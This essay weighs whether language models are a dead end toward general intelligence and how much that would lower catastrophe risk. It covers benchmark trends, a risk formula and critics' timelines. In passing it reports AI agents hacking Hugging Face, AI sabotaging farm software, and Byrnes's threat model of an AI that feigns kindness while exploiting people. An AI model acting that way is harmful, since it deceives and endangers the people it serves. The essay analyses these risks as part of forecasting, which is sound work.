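No single test can track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and 149 for o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, a record that *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) described as ahead of the earlier trend. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since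 September 2024, whereas on a plateau it would have barely risen.

It is harder to say whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four measures and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributed to reasoning models. In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that the slope of the index roughly doubled in 2024 almost entirely because of OpenAI, and that Anthropic's own slope doubled only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the blogger suspects that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. On this reading, progress is fast and fairly steady, which supports neither a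 plateau nor runaway acceleration.

A one-point rise at the top of the index need not represent the same gain in ability as a one-point rise at the bottom. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that mathematics drives much of the movement at the high end. He prefers METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. The horizon has also grown faster since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed it in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth therefore looks real, but there is good reason to distrust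 any particular number of hours. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The most surprising evidence concerns pretraining, the initial training on text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of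 the loss, expresses the model's uncertainty as a rough number of equally likely continuations. It fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

This chart partly supports Marcus. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. People who said in 2025 that OpenAI's models were no longer gaining much from pretraining were right, but they were wrong to infer that the models had stopped improving. o3 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher on Epoch's index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Pretraining later started to improve again too.

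Observers disagree about how much the sudden drop means. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. A commenter, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was simply catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years before it solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rate since February is a poor guide to the next few years. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has also noticed that neither its own index nor Epoch's shows a matching jump. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) shared a curve of Anthropic's loss. The loss kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, and it seems to have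 fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 paper on scaling that Marcus criticised. He agrees that loss is an incomplete measure, because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer than any of this evidence to answering Marcus's point about unfamiliar problems. It puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using surrounding software adapted to OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz relayed in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard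 setup, which is the fairer figure for a claim about general ability because people who adapt the software may supply some of the insight.

Even a rise to 70.3% in eight months is remarkable on a test that demands something like the planning LeCun described. A system cannot do well at an unfamiliar game without some grasp of what its moves will do. But the environments are small and tidy, unlike the physical world. The low starting score is also some evidence for Marcus's view. In March, models already used for professional software work got almost nothing right on puzzles that people could solve, which is how he would expect a system to behave when its training has not prepared it.

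The most dramatic results were in mathematics, where AI solved two open problems whose answers could not have been looked up. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a transformation that respects addition and cannot stretch things without limit) on a certain infinite-dimensional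 space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) explains that the model built a counterexample, so the answer is no.

### Answers that a computer can check

The record contradicts a plateau, but it does not settle whether language models are a dead end, because the largest gains have come on tasks whose answers can be checked. A program can check a formal proof, tests can check software, and a game in ARC-AGI-3 shows whether the player has won. Reinforcement learning depends on such checks across an enormous number of attempts. Advice on whether a company should enter a new market can't be checked in this way, because the results may take five years to arrive and people will still argue about them. Developers can ask people to rate the model's advice, but that trains the model to give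 advice that people like.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, which makes their observation harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. LeCun made nearly the same distinction in his remarks in Seoul, which 박 reported. His exception for mathematics and software is consistent with his theory. If text is inadequate because it leaves out the physical world, language models should be least limited in mathematics, since everything that matters about a proof is on the page.

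The gap can be seen within a single programming task. METR asked software maintainers whether they would accept changes to their software that AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, according to METR's *Notes* (March 2026). The tests caught code that didn't work, but the maintainers also cared how easy the code would be to deal with later. A single score can also hide how reliable an agent is. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, the Berkman Klein Center (2026) notes. If an agent that succeeds on 90% of jobs always fails on the same 10%, its user can learn to avoid those jobs, but if it fails at random, someone has to check everything.

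The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can widen while models improve at both, as it would if they got much better at proofs and somewhat better at judgement. Part of the gap may also come from measurement, because the lack of a checkable answer makes a task hard to score as well as hard to train on. The range of checkable work can also grow, since much open-ended work contains parts that a computer can check, and developers have a strong incentive to find more of them. However, nobody has shown that skill at proofs turns into judgement about messy affairs, and the example of human mathematicians suggests that it may not.

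### What would change people's minds

The existing evidence is against a plateau. For the claim to become credible again, the best scores on new tests would have to stay nearly flat for a year or more while AI companies kept spending. The tests would have to be new because scores on old ones level off once models answer nearly every question correctly.

The claim that language models are a dead end needs a different test for each supposed defect. LeCun should reconsider if a robot running on something recognisably descended from a language model could clear up a stranger's kitchen, including objects it had never encountered, and recover when things went wrong. The objection about continual learning would be answered if an agent that had spent six months in a job did clearly better than a fresh copy of the same model with access to the same notes, and kept improving. Marcus left open the possibility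 that the October mathematics was a trick confined to checkable problems. That would become hard to maintain if the same training produced large gains in work that only experienced people can judge, and the judges didn't know who or what had done it.

People who expect language models to reach general intelligence should also say what evidence would make them less confident. Two or three more years of spectacular proofs, with little improvement in how blind judges rate the models' open-ended work, should have that effect. Scores on the first day of a new test are also useful evidence, because nobody has had time to train models for the test or adapt the software to it. If scores on each new test start near zero but become high within a year, then developers are very good at teaching models particular things, but the models are still poor at learning unfamiliar things for themselves. If first-day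 scores approach human scores, it will be much harder to say what makes language models a dead end.

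## How much would a dead end lower the risk?

If the critics are right that language models are a dead end, the world would presumably be safer for a while. How much safer is harder to say, but a short formula helps, mostly by showing which numbers the answer depends on.

### The arithmetic of a dead end

Let R be the risk of an AI catastrophe between now and some year T:

**R(T) = b + c[qL(T) + (1 − q)S(T)]**

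- **b** is the risk from AI that falls short of general intelligence.
- **c** is the chance that general intelligence causes a catastrophe if somebody builds it.
- **q** is the chance that language-model methods are enough to reach general intelligence.
- **L(T)** is the chance that general intelligence arrives by year T through language models, supposing that their methods are enough.
- **S(T)** is the chance that it arrives by year T through a successor, supposing that they are not.

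The part in square brackets is the overall chance that general intelligence arrives in time to matter. If language models are certain to be a dead end, q is 0, the term with L disappears, and the risk is b + cS(T). The popular argument for calm then works only if both b and S(T) are close to zero.

These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them, and readers can substitute their own. Let q be 0.6, c be 0.2 and b be 0.005, and let L be 0.5 and S be 0.1 over the next five years. Then qL is 0.3 and (1 − q)S is 0.04, so general intelligence has a 34% chance of arriving in that time. Multiplying by c gives 6.8%, and adding b gives a total risk of 7.3%. If language models are a dead end, only a successor could produce general intelligence, and the chance of that is 10%. Multiplying by c gives 2%, and adding b gives a total risk of 2.5%.

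| Illustration | L | S | Risk with q = 0.6 | Risk with a dead end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, successor unlikely | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.3% | 2.5% | Two thirds |
| Five years, successor more likely | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.5% | 5.5% | About a third |
| Twenty years | 0.8 | 0.65 | 15.3% | 13.5% | About an eighth |

Subtracting one risk from the other leaves cq[L(T) − S(T)]. A dead end therefore lowers the risk to the extent that language models would have been more likely than a successor to arrive by year T. If the two chances are equal, the dead end doesn't change the risk.

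A critic who says that a dead end cuts the risk sharply may be right, depending on S and the period. Raising S from 0.1 to 0.25 roughly halves the reduction, and I doubt anyone can tell those two values apart with much confidence.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. That estimate would put S near the higher value if the new paradigm could be scaled up quickly. Over twenty years, most of the reduction disappears because a successor has time to arrive. Hubinger's warning covered a decade, for which the reduction falls somewhere in between.

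Even in the most reassuring row, the remaining risk is one in forty, and four fifths of it comes from the successor. Being proved right would barely lower the estimate of someone like Newport, who presumably set q close to zero long ago, because his estimate was already about b + cS.

Most readers will be less certain than Newport. The risk is linear in q, so it falls in proportion to how much they lower q. If the critics' arguments move someone's q from 0.6 to 0.3, the risk in the first row falls from 7.3% to 4.9%, which is half the reduction they would get by becoming certain and setting q to 0.

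L and S are related, although the formula treats them as independent. Both depend on the same chips, money and researchers, all of which could move to a successor after bad news about language models. The formula also leaves out the possibility that both methods work and the successor produces general intelligence first. If L and S were independent, general intelligence would have a 93% chance of arriving within twenty years in a world where language models suffice, rather than the 80% in the table. The twenty-year risk before the bad news would then be 16.9%, and a dead end would cut it by a fifth. But that assumes people would search for a successor just as hard while language models were succeeding, which seems unlikely.

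### Timing and outcome

Byrnes is about as sure as anybody that language models will fall short, and he is also among the most worried people in the field. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he asks whether a plateau would show that the worry about extinction is wrong, and answers "No no no, a million times no". He thinks a plateau would be a good reason to believe that transformative AI is not imminent, but he doesn't see why it would make anyone much more confident that it will go well when it comes. In the formula, evidence of a dead end lowers q and leaves c unchanged.

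Byrnes gives two examples of writers who miss this. One is Venkatesh Rao, who argued that a language model trained on internet text won't become a powerful agent, although an AI trained with a robot body could. Byrnes grants this for the sake of argument. People will then build AI with robot bodies sooner or later, so somebody should ask whether that AI would be dangerous, but Rao stops at the conclusion that AI needs a body.

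In "Why I am not an AI doomer", Sarah Constantin agrees that general intelligence is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She rejects only the claim that this will happen soon and through scaling language models. Byrnes thinks she should have picked a different title. The title is defensible if it refers to the next few years, but anyone who accepts her premises has set c close to 1, so even a small S is alarming.

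In April 2023, Byrnes felt fairly safe ruling out transformative AI for that year and probably for 2024, but thought uncertainty should grow after that. He considered ten or twenty years more than enough for people to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. S can therefore be large for 2045 even if a critic shows that it is tiny for next year.

His argument needs a qualification, which he supplies himself. He would much rather have transformative AI later than sooner, because he thinks people are making slow but steady progress in preparing for it. If he is right, c falls with time, and a delay improves the outcome as well as postponing it. Suppose c is 0.2 for language models but 0.15 for a successor that arrives after more preparation. A dead end then lowers the twenty-year risk from 14.0% to 10.3%, a reduction of a little over a quarter. This is probably the strongest long-run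 argument in favor of a dead end, but the benefit depends on people using the extra time to prepare.

### Would a successor be safer than a language model?

The formula's other large simplification is that it holds c equal for both routes, which Byrnes rejects. He said in 2023 that he would worry slightly less if he believed that plain language models were enough for transformative AI. He explains why in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expects the successor to be "brain-like AGI", which would use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain and, most importantly, would get its competence from reinforcement learning.

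A language model gets most of its competence from imitation. Initial training on text that people wrote directly makes the model more likely to write the same words in the same places. Byrnes points out that this is odd. Someone who watches a stranger queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. People also have social instincts, which make them want to fit in and be liked. Without those instincts, knowledge about other people is only a means to an end, like a hunter's knowledge of deer.

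A language model learns kind behaviour by imitation, so it usually has no ulterior motive when it acts kindly. A brain-like AI would get its desires from a reward function, which is code that scores what happens to it. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes the AI care about people for their own sake. Byrnes expects that, unless somebody solves this problem, such an AI will treat people as one more mechanism to exploit and act kindly only while doing so serves its goals.

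To show how much of language models' ability comes from imitation, he guesses the chance that one produces a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce it with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Initial training raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and training on checkable problems to 30%. Initial training therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards multiplies it by only 300. He made these guesses in mid-2025 and warned that the conclusion might stop holding as developers added more reinforcement learning, and they have since added a lot. By his reasoning, language models have probably been losing some of their advantage.

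Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, adds that a successor would arrive with little warning. He thinks it could go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, perhaps much less, so developers would have almost no chance to learn from weaker versions in use. One commenter replied that people would build weaker versions first and could combine them with language models and imitation, making the change more gradual. That seems the more natural guess about how engineers behave. The combination would also let a successor inherit some of the good habits that Byrnes credits to imitation.

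Other critics of language models expect the opposite. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), Marcus says that "you can't really align" language models, because a developer can tell them not to hallucinate or do harm and they may do it anyway. He wants a much stronger solution to the alignment problem. If a successor came with one, c would be lower on that route, but Marcus didn't say that a successor would. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, promises on its website that its new systems will be "controllable and safe", but this is an aim and not yet a result. Byrnes had earlier complained about researchers who seek a replacement for language models and describe their work in terms of safety. He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken.

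This disagreement can determine whether a dead end lowers or raises the risk. If c stays at 0.2 for language models but is 0.5 for a successor, which is still lower than Byrnes would go, then with S at 0.1 a dead end reduces the five-year risk by about a third, from 8.5% to 5.5%. Over twenty years it increases the risk from 23.1% to 33%, because a more dangerous technology replaces a safer one. If c is instead 0.05 for a successor, as someone who agrees with LeCun might estimate, a dead end lowers the twenty-year risk from 11.4% to 3.8%.

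Nobody has built a successor, so there is little evidence for either view. Byrnes at least describes a mechanism, but it applies to one kind of successor, and LeCun is trying to build another. Setting c equal for both routes is a reasonable starting assumption for someone who can't choose between the two views, but the evidence doesn't establish that the values are equal.

### Danger without general intelligence

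A dead end does not change b, which is assumed in the popular argument to be close to zero. Noah Smith used to hold a similar view, at least about the language models of 2023, but has publicly changed his mind.

Smith (February 2026) wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny was now mostly outside its control. When readers asked what had happened to his optimism, he replied in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that his rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood, but that he had also become much more worried about AI killing people, as distinct from just overtaking them.

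Smith still thinks he was roughly right about the products of early 2023, which were only chatbots, but he says he was wrong to write "LLMs" when he meant "chatbots". A chatbot is only one way to use a language model. Computer code is also a language, and it is easier to learn in one respect, because a computer can check whether the code works. Once developers had built agents that write and run programs from start to finish, a language model could act on anything that software controls. Smith admits that he should have foreseen this.

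He remains calm about the scenario in which AI dispenses with people, for reasons that a critic of language models could fully accept. An AI would first need to control the whole chain that produces more AI, from mines and refineries to chip factories, data centres and robots. Robots are still rudimentary, and he thinks AI would also need new algorithms, for example to give it a long memory, before it could survive without us.

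Two other dangers worry him more. One is that AI will soon write the software in tractors, harvesters and food factories. If that software failed or an AI sabotaged it, people could starve before anyone repaired it, especially if few people still knew how to program. He cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz minutes later, but that result falls far short of showing that a society would forget how to code. Smith doesn't consider this the greatest danger, because rival companies make many different AIs, and people could probably use one to fix what another had broken.

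Smith most fears that someone who wants to kill everyone will get an AI to design viruses and break into automated laboratories to make them. He cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. But answering questions about experiments is easier than carrying them out, and a design that looks deadly on a computer may do nothing in a body. GPT-5.2's reply to Smith included a similar point about the need for experiments. The reply described a catastrophe through one compromised laboratory as unlikely but "not negligible", and extinction as less likely still.

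Claus Wilke, who develops AI for designing proteins and has designed viruses by computer, thinks Smith doesn't know enough about the subject. One blogger titled their notes on his reply *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke's experience should count for a lot. But a catastrophe need not kill us all, so that title could be true even if b were uncomfortably high.

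In Smith's scenario a person supplies the motive, so the AI needs no ambitions of its own. It is less clear whether the AI needs general intelligence. An AI that could take over laboratories around the world and design a working plague would arguably already be general, in which case the risk belongs under c and a dead end would remove much of it. But language models improve fastest on tasks like breaking into computers, because the attempt either works or doesn't, whereas a virus design can only be checked in a laboratory. A language model could therefore become very dangerous as a hacker while remaining mediocre at designing viruses, and a skilled human accomplice might supply the missing expertise.

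LeCun would set b very low because he regards the summer's incidents as preventable. In the best known, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible. An OpenAI safety researcher shares LeCun's low opinion of security at AI companies, but they disagree about whether anyone will fix it. The researcher considers poor security one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world".

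If b were 3% over five years instead of half a percent, a dead end would lower the risk in the table's first row from 9.8% to 5.0%, a reduction of about half instead of two thirds. Over a longer period b would probably grow, even without general intelligence. Smith expects competition to push people out of any work where AI is cheaper and a computer can check the results, and that could happen even if language models never learn to do other kinds of work.

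## Do the critics mean "not soon" or "not ever"?

Someone who calls language models a dead end may still expect another kind of AI to reach general intelligence by 2035, or may think no machine ever will. Only the first view gives a reason to worry about the 2030s. In the formula above, S is small for the next few years and can grow afterwards if critics mean "not soon", but it stays at zero if they mean "not ever".

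### The dates the critics give

Most of the well-known critics mean "not soon", though few will name a year. The table gives each critic's latest statement about timing, and adds an older statement where the latest has no date.

| Critic | Date of statement | What it is about | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | October 2026 | Human-level AI | No date (in 2024: "at least a decade and probably much more") |
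| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | Superintelligence | "Eventually", no date |
| Gary Marcus | About December 2025 | General intelligence | Not in 2026 or 2027 |
| Cal Newport | September 2026 | Superintelligence | No date, possibly never |
| Richard Sutton | Autumn 2025 | Language models as a route | "Dead end", no date (in 2024: a 25% chance that we understand intelligence by 2030) |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | General intelligence | About ten years |
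| François Chollet, creator of the ARC tests | By about November 2025, as Byrnes describes his view | Superintelligence | Plausible or likely within 20 years |
| Steven Byrnes | About November 2025 | Superintelligence | Not within 5 years, roughly 50-50 within 20 |
| Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum | November 2025 | General intelligence | Less than a 0.1% chance by the end of 2032 |

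Karpathy objected when people took his ten years as a gloomy forecast. In a post on X after the podcast interview where he gave it, he called his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but added that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI" (Fortune, 2025). In the same article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicts that AI will surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. Karpathy's ten years end in the autumn of 2035, about five years after Altman's date but still within the decade that Hubinger's warning covered, so Karpathy and Hubinger could both be right.

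LeCun talks much more about what is missing than about when it will arrive. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, Nam (2026) reports that LeCun repeated his case for world models in Seoul and said Korea's manufacturing strength and AI talent could help build them. 박's account of the event gives no year for human-level AI. LeCun's figure of "at least a decade" comes from a 2024 interview about his own research plan, which means 2034 at the earliest. He has also advised people to distrust anyone, himself included, who claims to have the secret of general intelligence and promises it within ten years. That is good advice, but it isn't a reason to assume the work will take forty years.

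Sutton's 25% is also hard to use because he was talking about understanding intelligence, and it isn't clear whether he thought a working machine would follow at once. He treats 2030 as a goal that the field should strive for but will probably miss. Still, he puts the chance of success within six years at one in four, which is weak support for the view that nothing will happen soon.

In his predictions for 2026, Marcus ruled out general intelligence for that year and the next, but not for later years. He also expected work on world models and on hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules to increase, and he was glad that researchers had become more open-minded. "If anything would lead to genuine progress, it would be that," he wrote. By the middle of 2026 he had claimed on X that if the field had done everything he proposed in a 2020 article, it "might actually have reached AGI by now".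 He thought the field had already come a long way towards the first of his four goals, a hybrid architecture, and gave Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code as an example.

Taken literally, this implies a short delay. If six years of the right research might have been enough, and part of it is now done, the rest might take until about 2032. The post is weak evidence, since he wrote it partly to claim credit and "might" commits him to little. But he probably wouldn't have written it if he believed that general intelligence was generations away.

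Bouchard is the only critic in the table whose forecast nearly rules out general intelligence in the next five years. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of it before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Bouchard added that the true figure might be below one in ten thousand, and that the only reason to give a higher one was to stay near other people's forecasts.

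The main reason is that current AI learns slowly. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously allows a human professional 23 years of practice, which means the human learns more than 2,500 times faster. Developers can make up for slow learning where vast amounts of data exist, but there are few recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private negotiations, and useful skills must adapt when circumstances change. Bouchard does expect another paradigm to solve the problem of slow learning eventually.

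Two of Bouchard's supporting observations now look weaker. One was that nobody could point to a correct and novel idea from a language model in any scientific or academic field, but the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is such an idea. Bouchard also suggested an unfamiliar video game as a test that models would fail, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since done well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The point about slow learning still stands, because neither result shows how much training the model needed beforehand. But two surprises within about a year make a forecast of less than one in a thousand harder to justify.

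Byrnes agrees that language models won't reach general intelligence, but he thought Bouchard's 0.1% chance of a fast successor was far too confident. He said he wouldn't have bothered to reply to "less than 20%". Bouchard answered that his doubt about a fast successor was an intuition from watching AI and other fields progress. With the illustrative values used earlier (b = 0.005 and c = 0.2), an S of 0.1% gives a total risk of about 0.5%, nearly all of it from AI that falls short of general intelligence. An S of 20% gives 4.5%. Two people who agree completely about language models can therefore give risk estimates that differ about ninefold because they have different intuitions about what comes next.

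### How ten years came to count as a long time

A forecast that advanced AI was ten years away used to be alarming. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that "long" timelines to advanced AI had become "crazy short". She recalled that in 2016 somebody needed 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

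In Toner's account, people with short timelines before ChatGPT thought that extremely advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, and that preparation should begin at once because it could take that long. Their opponents saw no sign of it coming within thirty years or so and wanted to concentrate on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner considers that disagreement perfectly sensible. But many of the people who now count as sceptics expect extremely advanced AI in ten or twenty years themselves, and some of them still conclude that the focus should be on present harms.

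The philosopher Toby Ord takes up her point in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. His example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for general intelligence fell from about fifty years away to about five over five years, but it has not kept falling at that rate. According to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, the Metaculus median on 4 September 2026 was February 2033.

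Ord thinks the argument between short and long timelines is partly an illusion, because careful forecasters on both sides have very wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, famous for short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work, but he leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Someone with that distribution can truthfully say that transformative AI probably isn't coming soon and also that it might come before the election after next.

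None of this shows that the newer dates are right. One reader objected that timelines had shortened mainly among people in technology. When somebody asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, they laughed and replied "not in our lifetimes". The physicists and people in AI may each know too little about the other's field. Forecasters who read the same news can also shift their predictions in the same direction and be wrong, as many were about self-driving cars. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would take over radiology within five years, but radiologists still have jobs.

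Sceptical forecasts have failed too. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The page gives no date for dangerous AI, saying that a breakthrough might come tomorrow or take another ten years. So showing that superintelligence won't arrive by 2030 would refute Altman's forecast, but not the book.

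### Is general intelligence impossible?

An argument for "not ever" would be much more reassuring than any of these dates, because it would apply permanently. Newport comes close to making one when he writes that we don't know whether superintelligence is possible. He relies on the premise that a technology should count as speculation until somebody shows a realistic way to build it.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, an essay from about November 2025, Newport complains that Yudkowsky spent an hour-long interview on the dangers of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would create it.

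The complaint is fair, but not knowing whether something is possible is not evidence that it is impossible. Byrnes replied under the essay that if Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible in the way time travel is, he should say so "loud and clear". Byrnes would then answer that human brains exist, do things far beyond what language models can do, and work by algorithms that nobody has yet discovered but that are "not magic". If engineers put those algorithms on chips, they could run them faster and on a larger scale, and he thinks this alone would amount to superintelligence, even if the system never improved itself.

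The brain is very good evidence that matter can be generally intelligent. It is weaker evidence for anything beyond that, so Byrnes needs the extra step about speed and scale. Another reader accepted that the brain is purely physical but doubted that this makes superintelligence feasible. The reader pointed out that mind reading and uploading a mind to a computer should be possible on the same grounds, yet nobody is close to either. That is a good reason not to infer a date from the existence of brains, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible. The objection applies most strongly to plans to copy the brain in detail, since engineers may find another way to do what the brain does.

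Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a suitable behaviour more often than chance by a non-negligible margin. The paper proves that a method that could always do this efficiently could also efficiently solve an NP-hard problem. Hardly anyone believes that efficient methods for such problems exist. If they don't, the time needed would grow so fast with the size of the situations that the project would be infeasible in practice, even with perfect data.

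The proof depends on the word "always". Michael Guerzhoy argued in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how the pairs of situations and behaviours are distributed. A result about arbitrary distributions shows that some are too hard to learn, but human behaviour has a great deal of structure and may be one of the easier ones. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet software has found the exact answer for lists of tens of thousands.

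Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. It would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and it would have to allow for the biases of particular learning systems, which make them better at picking up some patterns than others. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition may be computation and deny only that engineers could feasibly produce it by learning from data, so the brain's existence doesn't directly refute them. But a child learns a language from a modest number of examples, presumably because evolution supplied useful biases. How hard such biases are to find is an open question that the theorem doesn't settle.

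In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that general intelligence in a machine is impossible. They reason that a computer can only run what somebody can express in mathematics, and that no mathematical model can capture the human brain and nervous system well enough to reproduce what they do. This is because the brain and nervous system form a complex system, which keeps changing, depends on its surroundings and never settles into the stable patterns that make a planet's orbit predictable.

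Landgrebe and Smith's key premise is that building an intelligent machine requires a model of the intelligence we already have. But aircraft designers never needed an adequate model of a bird, and evolution produced the brain without a model of anything. Nobody wrote down a mathematical theory of English before training a language model either. Training produced something that worked, and people are still trying to find out what it was. ChatGPT came out a few months after the book, which includes a chapter on why machines will not master human language. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that ChatGPT hasn't mastered language, only produced a good imitation. But a good enough imitation of a strategist or a virologist would be just as dangerous.

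A reader commenting on Newport's September essay cited an older argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. They start from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They argue that humans can see that some of these statements are true, so no machine can match us. The usual objection is that a person sees the truth of such a statement only by assuming that the system is consistent, and a machine can make the same assumption. People also have no proof that their own reasoning is consistent.

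The reader's definition matters even more. It requires a superintelligence to make no mistakes and to beat people at every problem, including deciding whether any logical statement is true. The reader grants that a machine that only made fewer mistakes than people could outperform them at most economically valuable work, but would call that machine a general intelligence. Someone afraid of AI could accept all of this and stay afraid, because a machine wouldn't need to settle every statement in arithmetic to take over a power grid.

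Someone who finds these arguments partly convincing can reduce their risk estimate accordingly. If the chance that general intelligence is impossible is p, the risk from general intelligence shrinks by that fraction over any period. With p at 10%, the twenty-year risk in the earlier table falls from 15.3% to 13.8%, so an impossibility argument has to be very convincing before it changes the estimate much. Even a conclusive argument would leave the danger from AI that falls short of general intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem also concerns human-like behaviour, which a dangerous machine may not need.

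### From "not soon" to "no need to think about it"

A common mistake is to argue for "not soon" and then draw a conclusion that only "not ever" could support. Newport's 2025 essay is a clear example. He imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who talks for an hour about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, and says he will worry about them "once you convince me we're actually close to cloning dinosaurs". Until then, "we have real problems to tackle". His argument depends on what "close" means, but he doesn't say how close would be close enough or how long a good fence takes to build.

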